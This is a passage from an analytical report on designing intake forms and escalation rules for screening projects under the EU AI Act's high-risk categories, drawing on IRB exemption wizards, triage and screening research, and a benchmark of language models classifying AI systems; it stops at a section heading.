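Cornell University tried to write plainer questions after researchers complained in a 2013 survey that they couldn't tell which form to fill in. According to *Is it a study or not?* (2015), one of Cornell's two decision trees begins by asking whether the data or specimens come from people who may still be alive, which a researcher can answer without knowing the regulations. The other tree is less successful because it asks whether an oral history "will or may draw broad conclusions" about a population, which is close to the legal test it was meant to replace. Cornell simplified the language after a couple of months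 of feedback from researchers and IRB members, but the account doesn't mention any check on accuracy.

For AI, an EU company could start by no longer asking whether the software makes decisions about people. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls within a listed use. It can matter later, but only as support for an exemption. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* gives the practical consequence: a hiring tool may be high-risk even if a recruiter is formally responsible for the final decision. The sales manager's "no" therefore told the screener almost nothing, and probably reassured him. (A US agency that follows OPM's reading would still have to ask about human review, so the same form won't suit both.)

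Some legal terms, such as "safety component", can't be neatly replaced with a factual question. According to a Mondaq summary of the draft guidelines, only the AI Act's own definition of that term counts. On the form, non-experts can instead answer whether the software is part of a physical product or a utility network, and whether a fault could hurt someone. They will answer "yes" for some harmless systems, and the expert can then apply the definition.

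### Revising the exemption wizard

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, which ran the pilot, made four main changes to the wizard afterwards, as the Association for Psychological Science describes:

- **Exclusions first.** Any question that could rule a study out of automated review moved to the beginning. In a live demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project was ineligible.
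- **Fewer categories.** The wizard now handles only surveys, questionnaires and interviews, classroom research, and secondary use of existing data. It sends other kinds of exempt research to the IRB.
- **Sensitive information.** If a study collects identifiers, new questions cover drug and alcohol use, explicit sexual behaviour, mental illness, criminal behaviour, immigration status and personal finances. Any of these sends the study to the IRB.
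- **Contrasting definitions.** The wizard explains terms in pairs, such as observing people versus interacting with them, or information that is about a person versus information that isn't. It also lists activities that don't count as research, such as a report on a single case.

The questions on sensitive information address the main weakness found in the pilot. They ask for facts an investigator already has, such as whether the study's questionnaire mentions drugs. Cutting the number of exemption categories should also reduce misses, because investigators have fewer chances to pick the wrong one, but it creates false alarms for everyone whose exempt research falls outside the remaining categories. The new definitions may reduce confusion over "research" and "human subject", but only if investigators read them.

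The partnership then began comparing the revised wizard with human reviewers. In September 2018, four or five institutions were taking part and the goal was up to 10,000 participants, according to the University of Miami's *FDP Meeting* (2018), notes by the university's faculty representative. Many investigators finished within a minute because their project was ineligible. The organisers counted these results too, which makes sense because a study sent to the IRB in the first minute has still been escalated.

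The results still appear to be unpublished. The partnership introduced all four changes at once, so the results could show only their combined effect.

### Disqualifying questions first

Moving the exclusions forward mainly saves time. The order doesn't affect which projects get escalated if "yes" sends a project to the expert, "no" leads to the next question, and people give the same answers in either order. The pilot's wizard flagged about 158 studies for possible human review. If each investigator had spent four minutes on the form instead of 15, they would have saved about 29 hours in total.

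When a "no" ends the form or skips the questions that matter, as in Hanif and colleagues' decision tree, the order of the questions affects how many high-risk cases are missed. An opening question can therefore safely send a project to the expert, but no project should be cleared on that question alone.

People can easily make this mistake when asked "is this AI?" Schnitzer and colleagues put that question near the start of their tool, where a "no" places the system outside the Act. Checking the scope first can spare people irrelevant questions. But their plain-language version describes an AI system as one that, among other things, "makes decisions with some autonomy", while the Act's definition also covers predictions and recommendations. The sales manager, who believes her software decides nothing, could answer "no" and leave before reaching any question about job applicants. An organisation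 could let people record that they don't think a tool is AI but still have them answer the remaining questions.

Iowa State University relies heavily on disqualifying facts. Its wizard certifies simple projects as exempt, such as anonymous surveys, interviews on non-sensitive topics and taste tests of ordinary food. Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) sets these limits on who can use it:

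- The participants can't include vulnerable groups, such as children, prisoners, undocumented immigrants or the researchers' subordinates.
- The study can't have outside funding, fall under Food and Drug Administration rules, or build a store of data for other researchers.
- Everyone working with the participants or their identifiable data must be an Iowa State employee or student, and nobody on the team may have a conflict of interest.
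- The lead researcher must be entitled to run a study without a supervisor.
- Every procedure must fit a category that the wizard supports, and none may be on its list of exclusions.
- The research must present little or no risk, and the researchers must be able to protect confidentiality when they publish.

A study that fails one of these tests may still be exempt, but IRB staff have to decide. Some of the limits have little to do with danger to participants. The funding rule will produce false alarms, because a harmless survey doesn't become riskier when a foundation pays for it. But researchers know who is paying them, so hardly anyone will answer that question incorrectly. The last limit on the list is weaker because researchers have to judge the risk of their own study.

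### A description before any classification

A form that stops at the first "yes" may leave the expert with a single tick to read, so a short description should come before the questions. In the wizard demonstration at Temple University, investigators entered the study's title and purpose first. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend asking for an AI system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight. They say this improves accuracy, but they observed that people answered more confidently when a system's purpose was clear, which doesn't show that their answers were more accurate.

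Narrow questions should work better than an open box marked "describe your project", where the person filling in the form would probably write "a productivity aid that saves recruiters time". If the form instead asked what the software produces, about whom, who sees it and what they do next, that person would have to write that it produces a ranked list of job applicants, which recruiters use to choose whom to interview. A screener who reads that is much less likely to think of office software.

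The description can also expose wrong answers further down the form. Iowa State's wizard uses only closed questions, but researchers must then describe the study in writing on a separate form. The university compares the two and revokes the exemption if they contradict each other. It added this check because people might misread the questions despite extensive user testing and plenty of instructions. It plans to reduce or drop the check once it has confirmed that the wizard works, but the guidance gives no error rate.

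A description might also have helped the employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' observed sessions who thought of possible misuse when the tool asked about banned practices. The question began "Is your AI system intended to", followed by a list. The researchers blame the article of the Act on which the list was based, because it describes harmful actions and their results more than kinds of system. Someone who built a chatbot reads about manipulating people, realises that a chatbot could do that, and ticks the box, even though the question asks what the system is intended to do.

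Asking these employees whether the wording was difficult didn't reveal much. Only a quarter of those who gave an opinion in the follow-up said the wording was difficult, though the researchers had sometimes explained questions during the sessions. A better safeguard may be to tie each question to what the person has already written, for example "does the purpose you described include any of these?", though no one has tested this either.

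### Examples, doubts and exceptions

Examples were popular with users of Schnitzer and colleagues' tool, but nobody appears to have tested whether they reduce errors. The revised wizard's contrasting pairs seem a good model, because an example of what counts is more informative next to a similar one that doesn't. The Commission's draft supplies some pairs like this. For instance, software that assesses a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, but software that rates companies from their balance sheets isn't. Examples could also cause missed cases if staff treat them as a complete list and clear any use that isn't on it.

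Staff also need a way to say they don't know. The questions in Schnitzer and colleagues' tool offered only "yes" or "no", or a list ending in "none of the above". Users liked having a free-text box to explain an uncertain answer, but what they typed didn't affect the result. If someone ticked "no" and wrote that they didn't know what a safety component was, the tool could still clear the system.

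A "not sure" box that sends the case to an expert fixes this but leads to more referrals. Some people will tick it to avoid thinking, so the form should ask what they are unsure about. Often they will be missing a fact that the vendor can supply in one email. UC Irvine does almost the opposite, returning a study to the researcher if it was eligible for self-determination (*The Exempt Self Determination Process at UCI*, 2024). This saves reviewers' time, but a researcher who submitted a study out of caution may not submit the next one.

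Legal exceptions are a poor fit for a frontline form. Users of Schnitzer and colleagues' tool are asked to tick any Article 6(3) conditions that apply, and the Commission's draft shows how hard these are to judge. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders may be exempt, but probably isn't if it also marks some as "useful". Software that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions can meet one of the conditions and still be high-risk, because it also evaluates the recruiters and so profiles them. Modules that would each be exempt alone can lose the exemption if their combined output influences a decision.

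The draft says these conditions must be read narrowly, and the provider assesses whether one applies. A screener at a company that is only buying the software gains little by trying to assess this. The closest evidence is again from the wizard pilot, where some investigators misunderstood the exempt categories. Purdue University sensibly lets investigators complete a decision tree themselves, while the IRB writes the questions and determines which answers lead to an exemption.

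If the lawyer decides whether exceptions apply, she will see some tools that turn out to be exempt. Many of these referrals will be quick to settle, and she has to read the vendor's reasoning anyway if the company wants to rely on it.

### An untested question sheet

The sheet below combines these choices in an untested example for an EU company. Staff first describe what the software produces, about whom, who uses it and what happens next. They then answer all eight questions with "yes", "no" or "not sure". The questions simplify the Act's high-risk list and add product safety and profiling.

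| Question | Example of "yes" | Example of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it help choose, rank or filter job applicants, target job adverts, or assign, monitor or assess workers? | Scores staff on their sales calls | Totals sales by region |
| 2. Does it help decide who gets a place at a school or on a course, assess learners, or watch for cheating? | Marks essays | Books classrooms |
| 3. Does it help decide whether a person gets a public benefit, a loan, or life or health insurance, or which emergency calls come first? | Scores people applying for loans | Rates companies from their accounts alone |
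| 4. Does it use faces, voices, bodies or movements to identify people, sort them into groups or read their emotions? | Picks out a face in a crowd | Unlocks a phone for its owner |
| 5. Will the police, or anyone acting for them, use it to assess people or evidence? | Rates the reliability of evidence | Runs an accounting firm's own money-laundering checks |
| 6. Will border, immigration or court staff use it on people's cases, or is it meant to influence votes? | Helps assess asylum claims | Searches case law for a company's own lawyers |
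| 7. Is it part of a machine, vehicle, medical device or utility network where a fault could hurt someone? | Controls pressure in a gas network | Reports last month's electricity use |
| 8. Does it use information about individual people to score, predict or judge something about them? | Predicts which customers will cancel | Scores shipments by contents and route |

The eighth question is broader than the law, under which profiling matters only for systems already on the high-risk list. It is meant to catch uses that people miss because they misread an earlier question, but it will also produce false alarms. For example, it will flag a system that predicts which customers will cancel, which is usually not a high-risk use.

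Here are plausible answers for the sales manager's tool and two projects from Schnitzer and colleagues' study (the software that looks for fights in live video from trains and the in-house chatbot about cybersecurity). The answers to questions 2, 3 and 6 are "no" for all three. For this exercise, any "yes" or "not sure" sends the project to the lawyer.

| Question | Applicant ranking | Fight detection | Cybersecurity chatbot |
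|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring and work | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Biometrics and emotion | No | Not sure | No |
| 5. Policing | No | Not sure | No |
| 7. Safety | No | Not sure | No |
| 8. Profiling | Yes | Not sure | No |
| Result | Escalate | Escalate | Clear |

Two questions have clear answers for the applicant-ranking tool, so the sheet would miss it only if the sales manager misread both. No question prompts her to explain that a recruiter makes the final choice.

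Fight detection is harder. The software analyses how people move, but it may not identify anyone. The train company's staff might pass alerts to the police. The cameras are on a vehicle, and a missed fight could leave a passenger hurt, but it isn't obvious that this makes the software a safety component. Schnitzer and colleagues don't give its risk class. If the only options are "yes" and "no", a reasonable product owner could tick "no" four times. A "not sure" answer sends the project to a lawyer, who can ask whether the software stores faces and who receives the alerts.

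The chatbot should pass because it gives employees information and controls nothing, although the word "cybersecurity" might lead someone to tick "yes" for safety. The company may still have a separate duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. If managers began using the chat logs to judge which employees were careless, the answers to questions 1 and 8 would change.

The sheet would miss some general-purpose tools. Suppose the company buys an AI assistant to draft emails and summarise meetings, and staff honestly answer "no" to all eight questions. If the vendor advertises the assistant for any task in any department and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses under the European Commission's draft. It would then count as high-risk even though nobody at the company plans to use it that way. The vendor couldn't avoid this by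 excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its sales materials showed a recruiter using the product.

A ninth question could be whether the vendor presents the tool as suitable for almost anything. The lawyer would then receive a lot of ordinary office software to review, but she could assess each product once and keep a list of the results.

The list wouldn't help if a recruiter later pasted 900 CVs into the assistant and asked for a ranking. The company would have a new high-risk use without buying anything new, and according to the draft, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties. Iowa State requires researchers to go through its wizard again before they make certain changes, and every three years regardless. Three years is probably too long for office software that gains new features every few months.

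## What rule should turn answers into an escalation?

Sending a project to the expert after any "yes" or "not sure" is the simplest rule and misses the fewest high-risk uses. It fits the AI Act, under which one listed use is enough to put a system on the high-risk list. But it also raises many false alarms, which are worth accepting only if missing a case is much worse than doing a review. Nobody appears to have compared escalation rules on real AI projects, so the case for this rule is mostly arithmetic, with some support from medicine and from literature searches.

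### Two ways to set the same screen

Suppose a company screens 200 projects in a year and 20 of them are high-risk, twice as many as in the earlier example. A relaxed screen has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85, while a cautious screen has 0.95 and 0.60.

| | High-risk uses caught | Misses | False alarms | Cases experts read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed screen | 14 | 6 | 27 | 41 |
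| Cautious screen | 19 | 1 | 72 | 91 |

The cautious screen prevents five misses and adds 45 false alarms, or nine for each miss prevented. Better questions might reduce both misses and false alarms, but changing the rule usually reduces one and increases the other.

### How one wrong answer spreads

The table applies four rules to two projects from the untested question sheet. The sales manager's applicant-ranking tool should get a "yes" on both hiring and profiling, but somebody answers "no" on hiring. For the other project, software that totals sales by region, somebody wrongly answers "yes" on hiring.

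| Rule | Applicant ranking, wrong "no" | Sales totals, wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Any "yes" escalates | Escalated, because of profiling | False alarm |
| One point per "yes", two points escalate | Missed | Cleared |
| Decision tree that asks about hiring first and clears on "no" | Missed before anyone asks about profiling | Goes on to the next question |
| Two screeners apply the any-"yes" rule, one makes the mistake, and either can escalate | Escalated | False alarm |

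Under the any-"yes" rule, a wrong "no" causes a miss only if no other question catches the project. Tools like the applicant ranker should get a "yes" on two questions. If staff recognise each true "yes" 70% of the time, independently, the rule catches these tools 91% of the time. Software that controls pressure in a gas network should get a "yes" only on safety, so the rule catches it about 70% of the time.

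Wrong "yes" answers add up, though. If staff wrongly tick each of the sheet's eight questions for 2% of harmless projects, about 15% of those projects get at least one "yes" (1 − 0.98⁸). That is 27 of the 180, as many false alarms as the relaxed screen raises. At 6% per question, there are about 70. Even a good extra question therefore takes up some expert time.

Requiring two points would cut the 27 false alarms to about two. But the score would catch the applicant ranker only about half the time, because staff would have to get both answers right. It would catch the gas-network software only if somebody also ticked another box by mistake. Giving every listed use enough points to reach the cut-off alone would recreate the any-"yes" rule.

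A points score makes more sense when each sign is weak on its own, but somebody then has to decide how much each sign counts. Hoedeman, Puiman and colleagues (2022), in *A validated Screening instrument for Child Abuse and Neglect (SCAN)*, pooled records of 24,963 children from Dutch emergency departments to find the most informative questions, but their main analysis had only 102 cases of suspected maltreatment. A company with 20 high-risk projects a year has far too few to estimate weights for eight questions.

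### Which answers should end a decision tree?

A fast-and-frugal tree is a decision tree in which every question has at least one answer that ends the process. *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer, 2011) connected these trees to signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they want before they say "yes". The choice of exits sets how much evidence is needed, so a tree that escalates early requires much less evidence to escalate than one that clears early.

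Take three questions that each get a "yes" for 70% of high-risk projects and 15% of harmless ones, independently. At the last question, "yes" escalates and "no" clears. The designer chooses an exit for each of the other two:

| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Misses (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" escalates | "Yes" escalates | about 1 | about 69 |
| "Yes" escalates | "No" clears | about 3 | about 30 |
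| "No" clears | "Yes" escalates | about 7 | about 7 |
| "No" clears | "No" clears | about 13 | about 1 |

The number of misses ranges from 1 to 13, even though the questions and the quality of the answers are the same in every row. The two middle rows differ only in the order of their two exits. Putting the clearing exit first more than doubles the misses, because a project cleared at question 1 cannot be escalated by a later question.

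The tree in the first row is the any-"yes" rule, the only one here that suits a list of separate high-risk uses. Essay-marking software should get a "no" on the hiring question, so a tree that clears software on that answer would miss it even if every answer was correct.

Legal diagrams often let some answers clear a case. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) recasts the AI Act's classes as a binary decision diagram that starts with whether the software is an AI system. That order is efficient for a lawyer but risky for screeners, who often struggle with the definition.

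### What does a second screener add?

Suppose two people use the relaxed screen independently and either can escalate. Both miss a high-risk project 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time, so sensitivity rises to 0.91. A harmless project passes only if both clear it, which happens 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the time. The pair misses about two high-risk projects, and experts read about 68 cases, of which about 50 are false alarms.

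Compared with one relaxed screener, the pair adds between five and six false alarms for each miss it prevents, while the cautious screen adds nine. The second person also needs to read only the 159 projects that the first one cleared, since the others are going to the expert anyway.

This advantage depends on the two screeners making different mistakes. Suppose four of the 20 high-risk projects have descriptions so misleading (perhaps "a productivity aid") that everyone clears them. Each screener catches 14 of the other 16, so each still has a sensitivity of 0.70. Together they miss those four and an average of 0.25 other projects, so their joint sensitivity is only 0.79. If their false alarms are still independent, the two screeners now raise 13 extra false alarms for each miss they prevent. The company would do better to keep one screener and make her more cautious.

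When two people screen papers for a literature review, they catch nearly as many relevant studies as they would if their errors were fully independent. In a randomised online trial, reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues asked participants to judge 100 abstracts each. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single screeners caught 86.6% of relevant studies and pairs caught 97.5%. With fully independent errors, pairs would have caught 98.2%.

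That result probably overstates how much a second AI screener would help. An abstract describes a study in fairly standard terms, and its author isn't trying to get past the screener. Research on visual search suggests that case difficulty matters too. *Errors in visual search* concludes that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but are more likely to miss the same faint ones repeatedly. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants saw the same displays twice. On displays that paired an easier target with a harder one, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. If something similar holds for forms, a second screener will catch the careless slips but fewer of the deceptive cases.

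Other comparisons of single and double screening can't fully settle this. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers 23 tests in which single screeners missed a median of 5% of relevant studies. Three of the four evaluations behind those tests used a pair of screeners' findings as the correct answer, so a study that both missed didn't count as a miss. The median still differed widely by experience, at 3% for experienced screeners and 13% for less experienced ones, one of whom missed 11 of 19 studies in a single review. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suggest that vague review questions may be part of the reason.

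A company can make its screeners less likely to make the same errors by having the second read the vendor's documentation instead of the form. It may also be enough to double-check only some clearances. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* reports sensitivities of 98% to 100% for a method that accepts one reviewer's rejection if it rests on several reasons or on more objective criteria. For AI projects, a second screener would check a clearance that depended on judgement, but not one for software that only totals sales by region.

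### When is a review worth its cost?

Let *p* be the chance that a project is high-risk, *C* the cost of reviewing it, and *L* the loss that a review would avert if it is. Escalation costs *C* and saves *p* × *L* on average, so it pays when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a review takes 4 hours and would avert a loss equivalent to 400 hours, the threshold for escalating is a 4 / 400, or 1%, chance of harm. A screener who thinks a project is 97% likely to be harmless should therefore still escalate it, because the remaining 3% is above the threshold.

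The relaxed screen clears 159 projects, six of which are high-risk. That is 3.8%, well above the threshold, so it would pay the lawyer to read the whole cleared pile. The cautious screen clears 109 with one high-risk use among them, or 0.9%, so it stops in about the right place. The total costs are consistent with this:

| | Hours of review | Hours lost to misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed screen | 164 | 2,400 | 2,564 |
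| Cautious screen | 364 | 400 | 764 |
| Expert reads all 200 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

Both inputs are very uncertain. A review might take two hours or eight, and it also delays the project. *L* is harder to estimate because it covers only the loss that the review would prevent. If a missed use does 1,000 hours' worth of damage and a review would prevent 40% of it, *L* is 400. *L* also depends on whose losses the company decides to count. It could be small if the company counts only its own and a regulator is unlikely to notice, but very large if it counts the harm an unfair ranking does to 900 job applicants. With *C* between 2 and 8 hours and *L* between 40 and 4,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.05% to 20%.

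A screener also can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so the formula is of little use for individual forms. It's more useful for choosing between rules, where rough inputs are sometimes good enough. Moving from the relaxed screen to the cautious one takes 50 more reviews, or 200 hours, and prevents five misses. That is worthwhile if *L*, the loss from each miss, is more than 40 hours, so the cautious screen would still be the better choice even if the estimate of 400 hours were nearly ten times too high. Having the expert read everything takes another 436 hours and finds one more case. Nobody can estimate *L* well enough to tell whether it is below 436 hours, so that choice will have to depend on something else, such as how much time the lawyer has.

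### Would the extra cases overwhelm the experts?

"When in doubt, escalate" follows from a low threshold. The main objection is that *C* and *L* change as more cases are escalated. If the lawyer has 91 cases instead of 41, she may skim the files or take months to answer, and then each review averts less harm.

The reviewer would have to become fairly careless to cancel the gain from the cautious screen, which sends her 19 high-risk uses while the relaxed one sends 14. If she recognises all 14 when she has time, she would have to miss more than five of the 19 when rushed for the company to catch fewer. Delay may do more damage than carelessness, because staff who wait three months for an answer about a harmless tool may not submit the next form.

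Triage nurses in emergency departments face a similar choice when they decide how urgently each patient needs care. They can rate a patient as less urgent than they are (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covered 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, and compared the level nurses assigned on a common five-level scale with the care patients turned out to need. Sensitivity for identifying patients who needed critical treatment was 65.9% and specificity was 83.4%, close to the relaxed screen's results.

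Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate is low only because few patients are critically ill. About a third of those who needed critical treatment got a middling or low rating, including some with septic shock. Sax and colleagues warn that reducing one error may increase the other, and that over-triage may add to crowding, which earlier studies link to worse care. They didn't measure what happened to patients, so they can't tell which error did more harm. They call for more research on the right balance, so even hospitals with millions of records don't have a good estimate of *C* / *L*.

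Over-escalation is probably less dangerous for AI projects than the comparison with hospitals suggests. An over-triaged patient can delay care for someone who is getting sicker in the waiting room, but a project waiting for review does no harm if the company holds the purchase until the lawyer answers. Misses are also less likely to be caught later, because no lawyer sees a project that the screener cleared, whereas a doctor eventually sees most patients whom a nurse rated too low.

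The objection is weaker if a lawyer looks at each escalation briefly first, because most don't need a full review. A ten-minute look at all 91 cases would take about 15 hours. If the lawyer could then close half of the 72 false alarms, the remaining 55 full reviews would take 220 hours, and the total, including the first looks, would fall from 364 hours to about 235. Literature reviewers accept far more false alarms for each relevant item because each extra item takes them little time. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, an online crowd found 105 of 109 relevant studies and also passed on about 3,900 irrelevant records, or 37 for each relevant one.

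### Checklists that staff hardly ever tick

The any-"yes" rule doesn't guarantee a cautious screen, because people may seldom answer "yes". Dutch out-of-hours clinics had to complete a five-question checklist for child abuse at every child's visit, and one worrying answer made it positive. *The Value of a Checklist for Child Abuse in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* (Schouten, van Stel and colleagues, 2017) covers a year in which family doctors completed the checklist for 50,671 children and flagged 108. Over the following ten months, child protection services received reports about nine of the flagged children and 52 of a sample of 5,484 children whom the checklist had cleared, which implies about 478 among all the cleared children. On that estimate, the checklist flagged only nine of the 487 children with reports, or 1.8%. The other 99 flags were false alarms.

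Some of those misses weren't really the doctors' fault. The most common problem in the reports was emotional neglect, which a doctor can hardly recognise after seeing a child once, and some of the abuse may have started after the visit. A report also isn't proof of abuse. Still, the study shows that a form can be compulsory, short and strict and still miss nearly every case if it relies on things the person filling it in can't see.

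Hospital staff did better, at least on the figures researchers usually report. The review *Diagnostic Tools in the Detection of Physical Child Abuse* gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 for ESCAPE, a six-question emergency-department checklist used on 18,275 children. Hoedeman and colleagues later pooled data from ESCAPE and two similar checklists that nurses or doctors had completed. They cut the questions to three and measured how well the answers separated maltreated children from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.79 when they assumed that almost none of the screened-out children had been maltreated. It fell to 0.64 after they added reports about those children from the next three to six months, and the number of cases rose from 102 to 209.

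Two of the three hospital groups had also screened fewer than half of the children who came in. A company that looks only at its escalated projects could likewise overestimate how well its own form works.

### Do people overlook high-risk uses because they are rare?

Part of the reason screeners answer "yes" too rarely may be that they get used to harmless cases. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also found an effect at less extreme rates. Its participants found 58% of targets when prevalence was 50%, but 40% when prevalence was 10%, the base rate in the 200-project example.

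Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, replied that many of these misses are slips of the finger. They had 20 adults search pictures for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer. As tools became rarer, the miss rate rose from 10% to 31% without corrections and from 4% to 10% with them. The second increase was not statistically significant. Participants answered in under three seconds, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained misses in radiology, where people take longer.

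*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) still found a similar pattern in radiology. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them read the same images in a laboratory session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the laboratory session was a study, so the rarity of cancer in normal work may not explain the whole difference. But seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so at least those seven weren't too faint to see.

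Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants played IRB members and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Judging proposals is much more like reading an intake form than searching for tools is, and the result suggests that rarity would lead to more false alarms rather than more misses.

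Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people whether coloured dots were blue. When blue dots became rare, people who were told after each answer whether they were right called fewer dots blue, and those who weren't told called more of them blue. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same in visual search, with more misses when people got feedback and more false alarms when they didn't.

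A company's lawyer tells a screener when he has escalated a harmless use, but nobody tells him when he has cleared a high-risk one. No experiment here tested this one-sided feedback, but it seems likely to make him escalate less over time. The lawyer could counter that by telling him whether each case he escalated deserved her attention, as well as whether it turned out to be high-risk.

Particular kinds of high-risk use will be rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. A screener who sees hiring tools every month may never have seen software that watches for cheating in exams. This is a reason for the form to name each listed use, so that screeners don't have to remember them.

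Rewording the screener's task might also help. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, researchers told people to pick the item most similar to the target, whether or not a target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, rarity no longer had a detectable effect. A form could similarly ask "Which listed use is this closest to, and how does it differ?" before it asks whether the project is on the list. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI projects, but for the sales manager's software, the screener would have to write down how ranking job applicants differs from evaluating candidates.

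## Can a language model do the first screening?

A language model could catch some high-risk uses that a screener overlooks, but there is little evidence yet that one can safely clear projects by itself. It has an advantage over people who have grown used to harmless cases, because earlier forms can't affect its answer if the company runs each form in a separate session. But the published tests used models that are now out of date, and the two most relevant tests used descriptions that another model had written. Nobody appears to have measured how many high-risk uses a model misses on the forms staff actually submit.

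A company could use a model in two ways. The model can read the sales manager's description and classify the project itself. Or it can question her about the software and draft her answers to the form, whose ordinary rule then determines whether to escalate.

### The AI Act Evaluation Benchmark

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a model as a classifier. They first turned the Act's rules on prohibited and high-risk systems into flowcharts. They then wrote a prompt for each of the four risk classes. Each prompt gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the relevant legal text and told it to invent systems in that class. This produced 339 scenarios. The "correct" answer for each scenario is the class the prompt asked for.

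A different model, mistral-small3.2, then classified the scenarios. For each one, a search step found the articles of the Act that seemed most relevant and gave them to the model, which returned a single word.

| Class | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
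| Minimal risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

When the system answered "high-risk", it was right 82% of the time (precision), and it gave that answer for 88% of the high-risk scenarios (recall), or about 76 of the 86. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Swapping the precision of 0.82 and the recall of 0.88 would leave F1 at 0.85, but the system would miss more high-risk cases. A company choosing a screening model should therefore look at recall first.

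Even recall doesn't give the exact number of misses, because a high-risk system that the model calls prohibited still goes to a lawyer. The model put about 18 of the 156 prohibited and high-risk scenarios in the wrong class, and the paper doesn't break these errors down. The model's sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 88%, if it put all of them in the lower classes, to 100%, if it only confused prohibited with high-risk. The very low recall for minimal risk matters much less, because in most of those errors the model rated a harmless system as limited-risk.

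The precision would be lower in an ordinary company. A quarter of the benchmark's scenarios are high-risk, compared with 5% of the 200 projects the invented company screens each year. With the same error rates, precision would fall from 82% to about 41%, so most of the files the model sent to the lawyer wouldn't need her review.

Davvetas and colleagues present the test as a showcase for their data and expect larger models or better prompts to improve on it. Much stronger models are already available, so the 88% figure doesn't show how well the best models would do now. It also can't be compared with the six in ten easy cases that non-lawyers got right in Hanif and colleagues' experiment, because that experiment used different cases and a draft of the law.

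### Would it recognise a "productivity aid"?

A stronger model might score close to 100% on these scenarios and still do badly on real forms, which may describe prohibited systems less openly. For example, the benchmark lists one prohibited system as a "subconscious influence engine" that "subtly nudges shoppers to purchase high-margin products without their conscious awareness". A marketing manager who wanted to buy it would probably call it in-store audio personalisation.

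The model that wrote the scenarios had the legal text and instructions to make each prohibited case a clear violation. Its descriptions may therefore echo the Act's wording, which would make it easier for the search step to find the right article. Every scenario also has separate entries for the organisation's role, the intended use, the type of system, the input data and the field of work. Staff often leave these facts out. If the sales manager had to fill in the same entries, "CVs" under input data might reveal what her software does, even if she wrote "productivity aid" under type.

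The labels are also uncertain. No independent lawyer assigned them, and Davvetas and colleagues say legal experts still need to validate the data. In their own checks, they found borderline cases, such as a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which is labelled high-risk but might be prohibited. They also based the limited-risk class partly on Article 10 of the Act, whose data-governance duties apply to high-risk systems, so a lawyer might want to see some of the scenarios labelled limited-risk.

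*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) provides a more realistic description. An undergraduate research programme had a language model score every applicant for passion, clarity of purpose and resilience, and the coordinator drew up a shortlist from the scored list. The paper calls this triage and stresses that human judgment remained central to all selection decisions. That may well be true, but the sales manager could write the same about her applicant-ranking software. In the EU, a lawyer should at least look at a tool like this, so a screening model would have to give more weight to the fact that the tool scores applicants than to the assurance about human judgment.

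### Tests on research proposals

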